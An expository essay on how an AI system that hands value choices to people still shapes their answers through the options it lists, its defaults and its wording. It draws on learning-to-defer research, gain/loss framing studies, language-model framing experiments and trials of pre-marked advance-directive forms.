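# How an AI system's wording, defaults and choice of options shape the value judgments it asks people to make

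## What an AI system still decides when it hands a choice to a person

Deferral is when an AI system hands a choice to a person instead of making it itself. A program that reads X-rays may pass the unclear ones to a radiologist. A chatbot that helps a family plan care may describe two arrangements and ask the family to pick one. Engineers use deferral to reduce errors, and some writers on AI ethics recommend it for moral choices, so that people keep making those choices themselves. But before the person sees the choice, whoever is asking has already listed the options, worded them and decided what will happen if the person doesn't answer. Psychologists and political scientists have shown for decades that such details change answers. An AI system that writes the question can therefore shape an answer that everybody afterwards treats as the person's own.

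Classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, have been able to withhold an answer since the 1950s. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) also considers the person who then has to answer. In its setup, a model either predicts or outputs PASS, which hands the case to an outside decision-maker, who often has information the model lacks. Suppose a model that screens for melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment. If the decision to pass depended only on the model's confidence, all of these cases would go to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues call training that accounts for both the model's and the decision-maker's errors "learning to defer".

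Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard rule. Write x for the case, y for its true label and m for the expert's answer. The best policy defers whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x),

that is, whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the likeliest label. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, work with a simpler version, under a name that covers the whole family of methods. Their model scores photographs from wildlife cameras between 0 and 1 according to whether they show an animal, and it hands over the ones that score in an uncertain band. On their data individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two, picture by picture, would have reached 99.4%, which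 is why deferral appeals to engineers.

All of this work assumes that the human's answer already exists and the system only collects it. Madras and colleagues model the decision-maker as a fixed, unknown black box. According to Bondi and colleagues, most earlier work assumed that people behave the same in a human-AI team as they do alone, an assumption that failed in their experiments on deferral messages. Mou and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing for tired experts. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers and adjusts how often it defers. But fatigue comes from the working day rather than from the question. The method also requires answers that someone can mark as right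 or wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

The answer to a value question depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable she would be without him, the choice would still be hard, because he has no rate of exchange between the two goods. Philosophers test for this by imagining a slight improvement to one option. If the options were equal in value, the improvement would decide the choice. It does not decide the student's, so neither option is better and they are not equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang acknowledges that a minority thinks all such hardness ultimately results from missing knowledge.

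In practice, decisions involve both facts and values. Wang also describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver may travel. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and several other outcomes. Such a simulation can eliminate any rule that another beats on at least one outcome and matches on the rest, but it cannot determine how many extra deaths fairer access across regions would justify, and the researchers left that to policymakers. Smaller, everyday decisions also involve both facts and values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave people dilemmas such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay in and prepare a presentation for work. They note that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

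The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) suggests that, if people wish to keep agency over their own morality, designers build agents to recognise ethical dilemmas and defer to humans. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes that a system can fall back on human deliberation when a question depends on disagreement between people. It also warns that different ways of asking will interact differently with human biases.

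On factual questions, researchers can detect that interaction by checking people's answers against an answer key. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, train a system to decide when a person should see extra information. They define the value of showing it as r₀(x) − r₁(x), the expected human error on case x without the information minus the expected error with it. When this value is negative, the system should withhold the information. Calculating both errors requires comparing the person's answer with a true label. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, let an AI agent limit the moves available to players of a wildfire-fighting game. In a study with 1,600 participants, players with this support did about 30% better than players on their own. The researchers could call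 this an improvement because the game had a score.

Without a label or a score, the only finding left is that people answered differently. A right answer may exist even for value questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes it as the answer a person would give with biases corrected, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. But nobody has that answer to compare with the one the person gave.

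### What the asker controls

The deferral message is everything the person sees when the system defers. The system chooses which options to include, what the default is, how to word the tradeoff and whether to recommend an option. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) catalogues many such tools for human askers, from pension providers to parents at bedtime, and concludes that "there is no neutral architecture". The system cannot avoid using these tools, because any question it asks must have options, wording and an outcome if the person doesn't answer.

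The option set consists of the alternatives the person sees, which may not be all that exist. Leaving some out is not in itself improper. More options make it more likely that one of them fits, but they also take more work to compare. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting with four or five, none of them plainly worse than another, and offering more on request. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, is concerned with larger decisions, such as a choice of career, where AI systems rank paths and so make some futures look realistic while others go unnoticed. A person can have many options and still be choosing within a range that the system set. Ji's argument is philosophical and does not measure how often this happens.

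The default is the option that is already selected or that takes effect if the person does nothing. Every question has one, even if it is only that things stay as they are, and people choose an option more often when it is the default. An asker can reduce this effect by waiting for the person to make an active choice. Where that is impractical, Johnson and colleagues often recommend using as the default the option that most people pick when they have to choose without one. This is sensible advice for a pension fund, but on a value question it applies the majority's values to anyone who doesn't answer.

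The wording of a tradeoff includes its units, its order and the heading it appears under. Developers of voting advice applications, websites that match users to parties by asking for their views, have to make such choices for every item. *Issue framing in online voting advice applications* gives the example of a statement about a Dutch nuclear power station. The developers have to choose whether to write that the station should stay open or that it should be closed, and whether to put the statement under "Environment" or "Energy supply".

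An AI system that recommends an option usually also gives a reason, and it can change one without changing the other. In one of the dilemmas that Park and colleagues describe, an adviser can tell a parent to turn down a promotion because being present for the children matters, or because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The study's 121 participants chose which of three AI advisers they would rather consult. The most popular, with 40% of the choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. A reason based on people's own values evidently makes an adviser attractive even when the recommendation goes against those values, though this result does not show that the advice would have changed what participants did.

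### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers use "framing" for two things, and much of the argument about whether framing distorts people's answers depends on which one is meant. Equivalence framing describes the same outcomes in logically equivalent words, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others, so the descriptions are not logically equivalent. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage* describes the difference as one between varying how a speaker presents identical information and varying what the speaker communicates.

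*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives examples of both. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would probably agree that the two verbs mean the same thing, so this is equivalence framing, or close to it. By contrast, people tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. These are different claims, though both can be true.

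Equivalence framing can be tested without knowing the right answer, which is otherwise not possible for value questions. The test is what decision theorists call description invariance. If two descriptions pick out the same outcomes, a rational person's preference should not depend on which one they read. A 20-point gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in a question about Communist speakers is therefore at least partly due to the verb, whatever the right view on such speakers is. Emphasis framing can't be checked this way. As Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, the principle does not apply where the descriptions differ in content, and researchers have not treated the resulting shifts as irrational. A voter who hears about taxes and changes her mind may have taken a relevant point into account. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames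 competently, with isolated failures.

The line between equivalency framing and emphasis framing is not always clear. In one classic survey, 36% of Americans would let reporters from Communist countries work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% when the same question followed one about letting American reporters work in a Communist country. Although the wording was identical, Druckman places this nearer to emphasis framing because the earlier question introduces a new consideration, even-handedness. Which figure better reflects American opinion is a matter of judgment.

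### One question in four versions

In this invented case, an agency offers families a care-planning assistant, an AI system, which leaves the decision about where an elderly man should live to his daughter. He is fond of his house. His risk of a serious fall is 10% a year if he stays at home and would be 2% in a residence. These figures are also invented, but we assume they are accurate within the case.

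The assistant can write that the move lowers his yearly risk of a serious fall from 10% to 2%, or that it raises his chance of staying safe from a serious fall from 90% to 98%. This is equivalence framing because both statements carry the same information, even though the first describes a drop of four-fifths and the second a rise of less than a tenth. If the assistant shortens the second phrase to "staying safe", the statements are no longer equivalent and it has moved into emphasis framing, because a man can avoid falls and still come to harm in other ways.

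Suppose the message instead ends with "He will be moved unless you object by 5 pm." This is true because the assistant has set it up that way. The daughter need not reply if she agrees, but she also won't reply if she is in meetings until six, and the agency cannot tell which is the case.

Now suppose a carer could stay in the house overnight, which would cut the risk to 4%, but the message does not mention this. Its statements about the house and the residence are still correct, yet the daughter is shown a starker choice between her father's home and his safety than the one she really has. The omission may be innocent (the agency's list of services may not include night care), and she is unlikely to complain about an option she has never heard of.

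Finally, the assistant can add, "We recommend the residence, because of his risk of falling." This is also true, since it does recommend the residence. It could have recommended the house, because he has lived there for forty years. If the assistant has good information about falls, the daughter would be sensible to give its view some weight. It is less clear how well it can weigh the value of living in his own home against the risk of a broken hip.

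All of these messages would pass a fact-check, and none is plainly improper. The residence may really hold the room only until the evening, and the daughter may have wanted advice. Measuring the effect of the wording would require sending different versions to many families at random. If 70% of them chose the residence after reading the sentence about risk and 50% after the sentence about safety, then at least 20 in every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other sentence. The true number could be higher, since switches in opposite directions cancel out. The comparison would not identify those families or show which sentence was closer to what they cared about, and some of them may have had no settled view until the message arrived. With a single daughter and a single message, there is no comparison to make, and it remains an open question how much of her answer came from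 her and how much from the system that asked. The same question applies to any answer an AI system gets by deferring to a person.

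## Describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss

Psychologists have been measuring the effects of equivalence framing for more than forty years, most often with a problem about an epidemic.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it and were told to treat the estimates they were given as exact. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B. Another group read the same introduction and chose between C and D.

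| Programme | Description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 probability that nobody will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that all 600 will | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. The gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the sure programme, so expected deaths give no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on how willing someone is to gamble with lives, and a thoughtful person could choose either. It is much harder to justify choosing the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other. Yet if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have made the opposite choice had they read the other version.

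### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. They become less sensitive to changes further from that point, so the step from 0 to 100 deaths feels bigger than the step from 500 to 600. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. In the disease problem, the wording sets the reference point. People who read how many will be saved compare the outcome with 600 deaths and see survivors as gains, while people who read how many will die compare it with no deaths and see the deaths as losses.

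Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers to this. For an amount x, their estimates give

value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

If we take the probabilities at face value, the four programmes come out as follows:

- A: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- B: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- C: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- D: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

Most of the students chose the sure programme in the first pair and the gamble in the second.

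The extra weight given to losses does not explain this result, because the multiplier of 2.25 applies to both C and D, and D would stay ahead whatever the multiplier's size. The result depends on the exponent. If it were 1, A and B would tie at 200, and C and D would tie as well. The full theory also holds that people do not take probabilities at face value. Under the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of a gain counts as about 0.34, which hardly changes B. A two-thirds chance of a loss counts as only about 0.56, which raises D from −418 to about −353 and puts it clearly ahead of C.

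The estimates come from 25 graduate students who chose between sure sums of money and gambles for up to $400. When the chance of winning or losing was a half or more, all 25 mostly avoided risk with gains and mostly sought it with losses, so the pattern held for individuals and not only on average. But people may not value lives the way these students valued dollars. The calculation shows that the theory gets the direction of the switch right, but it can't be used to predict how many people will switch. The students' valuations were also not very steady, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between their answers to the same gambles in different sessions.

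Prospect theory has no rule for choosing the reference point. A health official could reasonably start from the 600 deaths experts expect, or from the fact that all 600 people are alive today. Whoever writes the question makes that choice, and the people who answer may not realize there was a choice.

### The size of the effect in moral judgments

The 50-point gap found in 1981 is much larger than the usual effect. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. They included an experiment only if its positive and negative wordings had the same expected value and it asked for a moral judgment, for instance about harm, fairness or honesty. Decisions about another person's surgery qualified, as would a daughter's choice of where her father should live, but a patient's decision about her own surgery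 did not.

In the experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Published averages tend to be too high because small studies that find little effect often go unpublished. McDonald and colleagues saw signs of this, with smaller studies reporting larger effects and a large cluster of results right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for it with a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the results spread evenly around the average. The method added 93 studies, which lowered the average effect to d = 0.22. The correction is rough because it treats the whole imbalance as a sign of missing studies.

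To convert these figures into percentages, suppose people's leanings follow a bell curve and one wording splits them 50/50. With d = 0.50, the other wording would move the split to about 69/31, a shift of 19 percentage points. With d = 0.22, the split would move to about 59/41, a shift of 9 points. Other common conversions give somewhat larger shifts, up to 25 and 11 points. By the same method, the 1981 result corresponds to a d of about 1.4, while experiments using the unaltered disease problem average 0.55.

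A shift of 9 points is easy to overlook in a single decision, but it adds up when an AI system asks the same question many times. If a system put an evenly balanced question to 10,000 families, changing from one wording to the other would change the totals by almost 900. A comparison between groups cannot show whether everyone shifts slightly or some people shift a great deal, so a 9-point gap does not imply that the other 91% of people are unaffected. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference in an earlier meta-analysis, which subtracted the gap between the groups from 100 and concluded that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same under reframing.

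Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem, which accounts for 116 of the 243 measured effects, and from close variants with a different number of lives or another catastrophe, which account for 91. Only 36 come from other problems. The average effect was 0.43 in scenarios with no lives at stake and 0.51 in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives some reason to expect framing effects on less dramatic questions too, such as how much independence to give up for safety, but it rests on just 25 measurements.

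### Whether the two wordings mean the same

McDonald and colleagues treat framing effects as evidence that moral judgment is unreliable. If people approve of an act under one description and disapprove under an equivalent one, at least one of the judgments must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. They conclude that moral judgments need the support of argument, not intuition alone. This reasoning works only if the descriptions mean the same thing to people, and several psychologists doubt that they do.

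David Mandel questions how the sure programme is described. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both of its outcomes. Readers may take the sentence to mean that at least 200 will be saved. A would then be better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, then C is worse than D for the same reason. A consistent reader who took both sentences this way would choose A in one version and D in the other, as the majority did in 1981.

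Mandel tested this in experiments published in 2014. The framing effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact, and returned when it said "at least". In a study published in 2016, however, Chick, Reyna and Corbin used examples and quizzes to teach participants that everyone not saved would die, and those who understood this still showed a clear framing effect. The "at least" reading therefore probably explains part of the effect in the disease problem, but how much is still disputed. This reading could matter for most of the research on moral framing, because 207 of the 243 effects in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or its variants. It does not explain cases without numbers, such as the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in the surveys about Communist speakers.

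Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a different doubt. They argue that logically equivalent sentences can carry different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and that listeners who hear "half empty" infer that it was full. Similarly, an official who says that 400 people will die may be revealing that she finds the programme unacceptable. An implied recommendation is what people infer about the asker's opinion from its choice of wording or default. Listeners have good reason to heed the official's implied recommendation if she knows more about epidemics than they do.

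Studies in which the same person answers both versions can test whether people respond only to hints about the asker's opinion. If they do, the two hints should cancel out and the effect should shrink towards zero. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with this design, and the average effect was d = 0.67, which is well above zero. It can't be compared with the 0.50 from separate groups, because the two calculations divide by different standard deviations. Hints are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could still be a large part of it, since a participant who doesn't notice that the questions match may take a new hint from each.

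Even if Sher and McKenzie are right about why people respond to wording, the response may not serve people well. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wordings at random, so the hint is false, although the participants cannot know that. Outside the laboratory, the hint's value depends on who chose the wording. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive, rather than that 10% die, may have good grounds for encouraging that patient. An AI system's wording would deserve the same attention if it followed from a well-founded view of the options. But it might instead come from the documents the system was summarising, the way the user put the question, or a habit picked up in training.

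### When a language model writes the description

Studies of language models give some idea of how often these other influences occur. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) had six models summarise Amazon product reviews and broadcast news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. The paper calls this framing bias, but it is not equivalence framing, because a summary that turns a neutral text positive has changed what the text says, whether through emphasis or plain error.

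The figure should be treated with some caution, because labelling mistakes alone could account for a fair number of the apparent changes. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's referees that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a check on 500 product reviews, and each comparison takes two labels. One referee also pointed out that a change of tone can be reasonable editing, and that without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models were worse than people. Alessa and colleagues answered that a summary of a customer's review should preserve the customer's judgment. That is convincing for reviews, but the case is harder for a message that asks a family to decide about care. The message may have to reduce a long file to a few lines, and the file often contains no single judgment to preserve.

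In an experiment from the same research, 70 participants read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, although the university and the paper describe it as being 32% more likely to buy. The researchers had deliberately picked examples in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Such cases made up only about 4% of the product summaries in the study's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, where the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment shows that a badly skewed summary can sway a purchase, but not how much an ordinary summary would.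 Buying headphones is also very different from making a moral choice.

A model can also adopt the framing of the text it reads, which matters if it then makes a recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. In each, a person was considering a serious step, such as a treatment or an investment, with a 20, 40, 60 or 80% chance of a good outcome. One version of the prompt gave that chance, and another gave the chance that the good outcome would not happen. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

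The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation explains only a little of the disagreement between wordings. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between wordings fell to 6.7%.

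Only 42 of 6,644 cases (0.63%) switched from yes to no or from no to yes. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the most frequent was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. This matters for deferral because systems commonly hand a choice to a person when they are uncertain. A system built on such a model might leave a decision to the user when the prompt gives a 40% chance of success, but advise against the same step when the prompt gives a 60% chance of failure. The framing of the prompt would then affect whether the user was asked to decide.

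Zhang and colleagues measured the models' advice but did not have anyone make a decision after reading it. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, without knowing which wording had produced each answer. Answers to loss wordings scored modestly higher than answers to gain wordings, both for how risky they made the step sound (3.51 against 3.24) and for how firmly they steered the reader (3.55 against 3.23).

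The result weakens the case for treating a model's wording as a useful hint. Suppose the daughter asks the care-planning assistant whether her father should stay at home, and mentions his 10% yearly risk of a serious fall rather than his 90% chance of avoiding one. If the assistant behaves like the models in this study, her phrasing makes it somewhat more likely to advise against his staying. If it then describes the choice in terms of falls, she may take this for an expert's independent concern, even though her own wording partly caused it.

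Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested both models and people with scenarios closer to the disease problem. Each of the four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk, and offered a sure option or a gamble. The models received every scenario in both wordings. With no further information, all six models chose the sure option less often when the outcomes were described as losses, with drops of 27 to 79 percentage points.

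The researchers also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. This reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a separate reason to choose the safe option. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may have recognised a famous problem or responded to the explicit mention of deaths. They add that the two versions of the outbreak may not be exact complements, since one mentions only the people saved. Mandel made a similar complaint about the original problem.

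The human part of the study involved 198 students at Penn State. When they had read no more than one card, they chose the sure option in 69% of the gain scenarios and 49% of the loss scenarios. This is consistent with an ordinary framing effect, but some of the difference may come from the topics or from tiredness, because the students always saw the outbreak and the money first, as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, as losses. When they had read two or more cards, there was no clear difference, but the cards may not be the reason, because the students chose how many to open.

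None of the six models reasoned step by step before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, in which Ge and colleagues compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. Choosing between a sure thing and a gamble resembles a textbook exercise with a known trap, so this finding may not carry over to advice on something like a career move. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, still changed its recommendation in 33.4% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues gave it.

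Together, these studies measured how people answered questions worded by researchers, how people reacted to a few skewed product summaries, and how models behaved on their own. None gave people a moral choice worded by a model and compared their answers with those of people who read an equivalent version. The estimate of 9 to 19 points for an evenly divided question therefore comes from human-written problems, most of them about an epidemic. Applying it to a question written by an AI system assumes that people respond to the system's wording as they do to a researcher's.

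## Pre-filled answers in end-of-life care forms

Most experiments on gain and loss wording asked people about imaginary epidemics, but hospitals ask real patients equally grave questions on printed forms. One such form is the advance directive, in which people state what care they want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. It typically offers a choice between treatment that prolongs life, even if it means more pain, and treatment that relieves pain, even if it means a shorter life. A doctor can explain what a ventilator does, but not how much another month on one would be worth to a particular patient. The hospital therefore leaves the choice to the patient, but like an AI system that defers, it still has to decide how to ask.

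### What patients chose when an answer was already marked

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave legally valid advance directives to 132 outpatients in Philadelphia with lung cancer or other incurable diseases of the chest. Each patient received one of three versions at random. In one, comfort care was already marked with an X as the overall goal, and five treatments, including a feeding tube and cardiopulmonary resuscitation, were marked as declined. In another, life extension was marked as the goal and the same treatments were marked as accepted. The standard version had nothing marked. All three offered the same options, and patients who disagreed with a mark could cross it out and initial a different choice.

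Much of the same team later ran a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), with 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. The share choosing comfort care depended on the form in both trials:

| Form | 2013 trial (94 forms) | 2020 trial (264 forms) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care already marked | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension already marked | 43% | 37.5% |

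The gap between the two pre-marked forms was 34 percentage points in the first trial and 26 in the second, in 2020. If the groups were alike, at least a quarter of the patients who returned a form in 2020 would have stated a different goal if given the other form. Both estimates are rough, with simple 95% intervals of about 11 to 57 points and 12 to 40 points. They also exclude patients who never returned a valid form, nearly half of those in the second trial. When the researchers counted everyone who returned nothing as not choosing comfort care, the gap in that trial fell to 12 points.

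In the 2013 trial, the marked option was also listed first, and people tend to pick the first option. The standard form also listed comfort care first, so order cannot explain the 16-point gap between the standard and comfort forms. Order may explain some of the 18-point gap between the standard and life-extension forms.

Of the patients whose form had life extension pre-selected, 43% crossed out that answer and chose comfort care. After the forms were returned, a researcher phoned the patients, explained how their version differed from the others, read their choices back and offered to change them. Two of the 95 patients accepted. One only named a new person to make decisions for him, and the other never returned a revised form. Halpern and colleagues take this as a sign that patients were content with their answers. The paperwork may also have discouraged changes, because a seriously ill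 person would have had to get signatures from two witnesses or a notary a second time.

### Whether the marks changed the care

The 2020 trial followed patients for a median of 18 months. The groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or the cost of inpatient care. Patients with the comfort form spent a median of 554 days alive and out of hospital, and patients with the life-extension form spent 550. The pre-filled answer changed 26 in 100 stated goals but had no visible effect on treatment. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out a loss of days alive and out of hospital, so it could have missed small differences in other outcomes.

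One likely reason is that advance directives often have little influence on care. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a study of dialysis patients, found that most of those who died during follow-up had received fairly intensive care, whatever they had said they valued. Families may also trust a pre-marked answer less. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023, conference poster) tested this idea by assigning 1,706 people to play a patient or the patient's spouse. Some of the patients filled in a form with comfort care already marked. Participants in both roles then imagined that the patient would die without life support but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. They were more likely to override the written choice if it came from a pre-marked form (odds ratio 1.3), apparently because they had less confidence in it.

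In a hospital, relatives and doctors can usually reconsider the choices on a form before deciding whether to use a ventilator. An AI agent that asks a question and immediately carries out the answer leaves no time for this, so the lack of any effect on care in the 2020 trial is little reassurance about such agents.

### The same choice in China and Britain

In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) used the Philadelphia design with 179 patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Shandong. The patients knew that their choices would not affect their treatment. When comfort care was already marked, 14 patients (32.6%) kept it, compared with 7 (16.3%) who chose it on a standard form that listed it first. The share doubled, but each of these groups had only 43 patients.

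Ye and colleagues found that 66% of patients chose life extension when it was already marked, compared with 32.6% when comfort care was. Comparisons with an unmarked form are less reliable, because the study used two such forms and the results differed widely. Life extension was chosen by 37.2% of patients on the form that listed it first and 58.1% on the form that listed it second. Much of this difference is probably chance, since moving an option to the top should not make it 21 points less popular. Marking life extension added either 29 points or 8, depending on which unmarked form is the baseline. The Chinese and American results both show a gap of roughly 30 points between opposite defaults, even though comfort care was far less popular in Shandong.

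The British experiment varied the wording of the options rather than pre-filling an answer. People in the United Kingdom who want to limit their treatment typically complete an "advance decision to refuse treatment". Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023), in *End-of-Life Preferences*, asked 801 UK residents online whether they would want comfort care or life-prolonging care if they were ever beyond recovery. Half saw a plain description of each option, as on American forms. For the other half, the comfort option began with a statement that the person wished to exercise the right to refuse treatment, and the alternative began with a statement accepting the care available. Of those who saw the plain wording, 84.1% chose comfort care, compared with 65.4% of those who saw the British wording.

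The 19-point gap is as large as the uncorrected average for gain and loss wording, but this is not equivalence framing. Relieving pain is a form of treatment, so calling comfort care a refusal adds a meaning that the plain version lacks. People can only refuse what they would otherwise receive, so an asker can also hint at a default through wording alone.

The participants were 34 years old on average, so end-of-life care was a distant prospect for most of them. In the older half of the sample, the effect of the wording by itself was not statistically significant. The experiment also let everyone choose between two goals, whereas the real British form has no option for prolonging life, so the experiment cannot show how many patients the real form influences.

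### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists explain default effects in several ways, and these explanations lead to different expectations about an AI system that fills in an answer. The expectations are inferences, because a hospital or a researcher set the default in all of the experiments above.

The simplest explanation for why people keep a pre-filled answer is that changing it takes some effort. They have to cross out a mark, initial another option and think about death. If effort is the reason, it should not matter whether a nurse or a machine filled in the answer. The effect should be weaker when changing the answer takes one tap, and stronger when a system asks many questions or asks at a bad moment. It should be strongest when a timeout answers for the user, because the default then stands even if the user never looks at the question.

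People may also read a default as an implied recommendation. If so, the default has most influence when they believe that the asker is knowledgeable and chose it on purpose. Suppose the care-planning assistant shows the daughter a form with the residence already ticked. She has reason to treat the tick as advice if she thinks it is based on her father's medical file, but not if she thinks it is just a software setting. She may be unable to tell, since the tick could come from the model's assessment, the agency's policy or a developer's arbitrary choice. The patients in Philadelphia knew that their form had been assigned at random, which should have weakened any implied recommendation, although they did not learn how the forms differed until later.

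People may also treat the default as already their own. A patient whose form pre-selects comfort care would then see choosing life extension as giving up comfort, while a patient whose form pre-selects life extension would see choosing comfort care as giving up time. Because losses weigh more than equal gains in prospect theory, the default would have a strong effect whenever the asker presents it as the existing state of affairs. An AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations could fill in a form with its guesses at the user's answers and head it "Your preferences". The user would then have to reject an answer already labelled as theirs, instead of giving one. A right guess could save a tired person a lot of work, but a wrong one might be just as hard to give up.

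### The size of default effects and the dispute over nudges

A meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would shift a group that would otherwise split evenly to about 75/25 in favor of the default. The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two studies, people moved away from the default. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices. They also had larger effects when they worked as a recommendation or as the status quo, which suggests that the effort of changing a default is only part of the explanation.

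The published average may again be too high because of missing studies, and researchers disagree about how much this publication bias has inflated the evidence on nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or the financial incentives, and defaults are the best-known kind. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and reported an average of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how such bias arises, and got a corrected average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

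Neither reanalysis shows that defaults have no effect. Maier and colleagues separately estimate the effect of "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults. Correction lowered this estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was an effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their conclusion.

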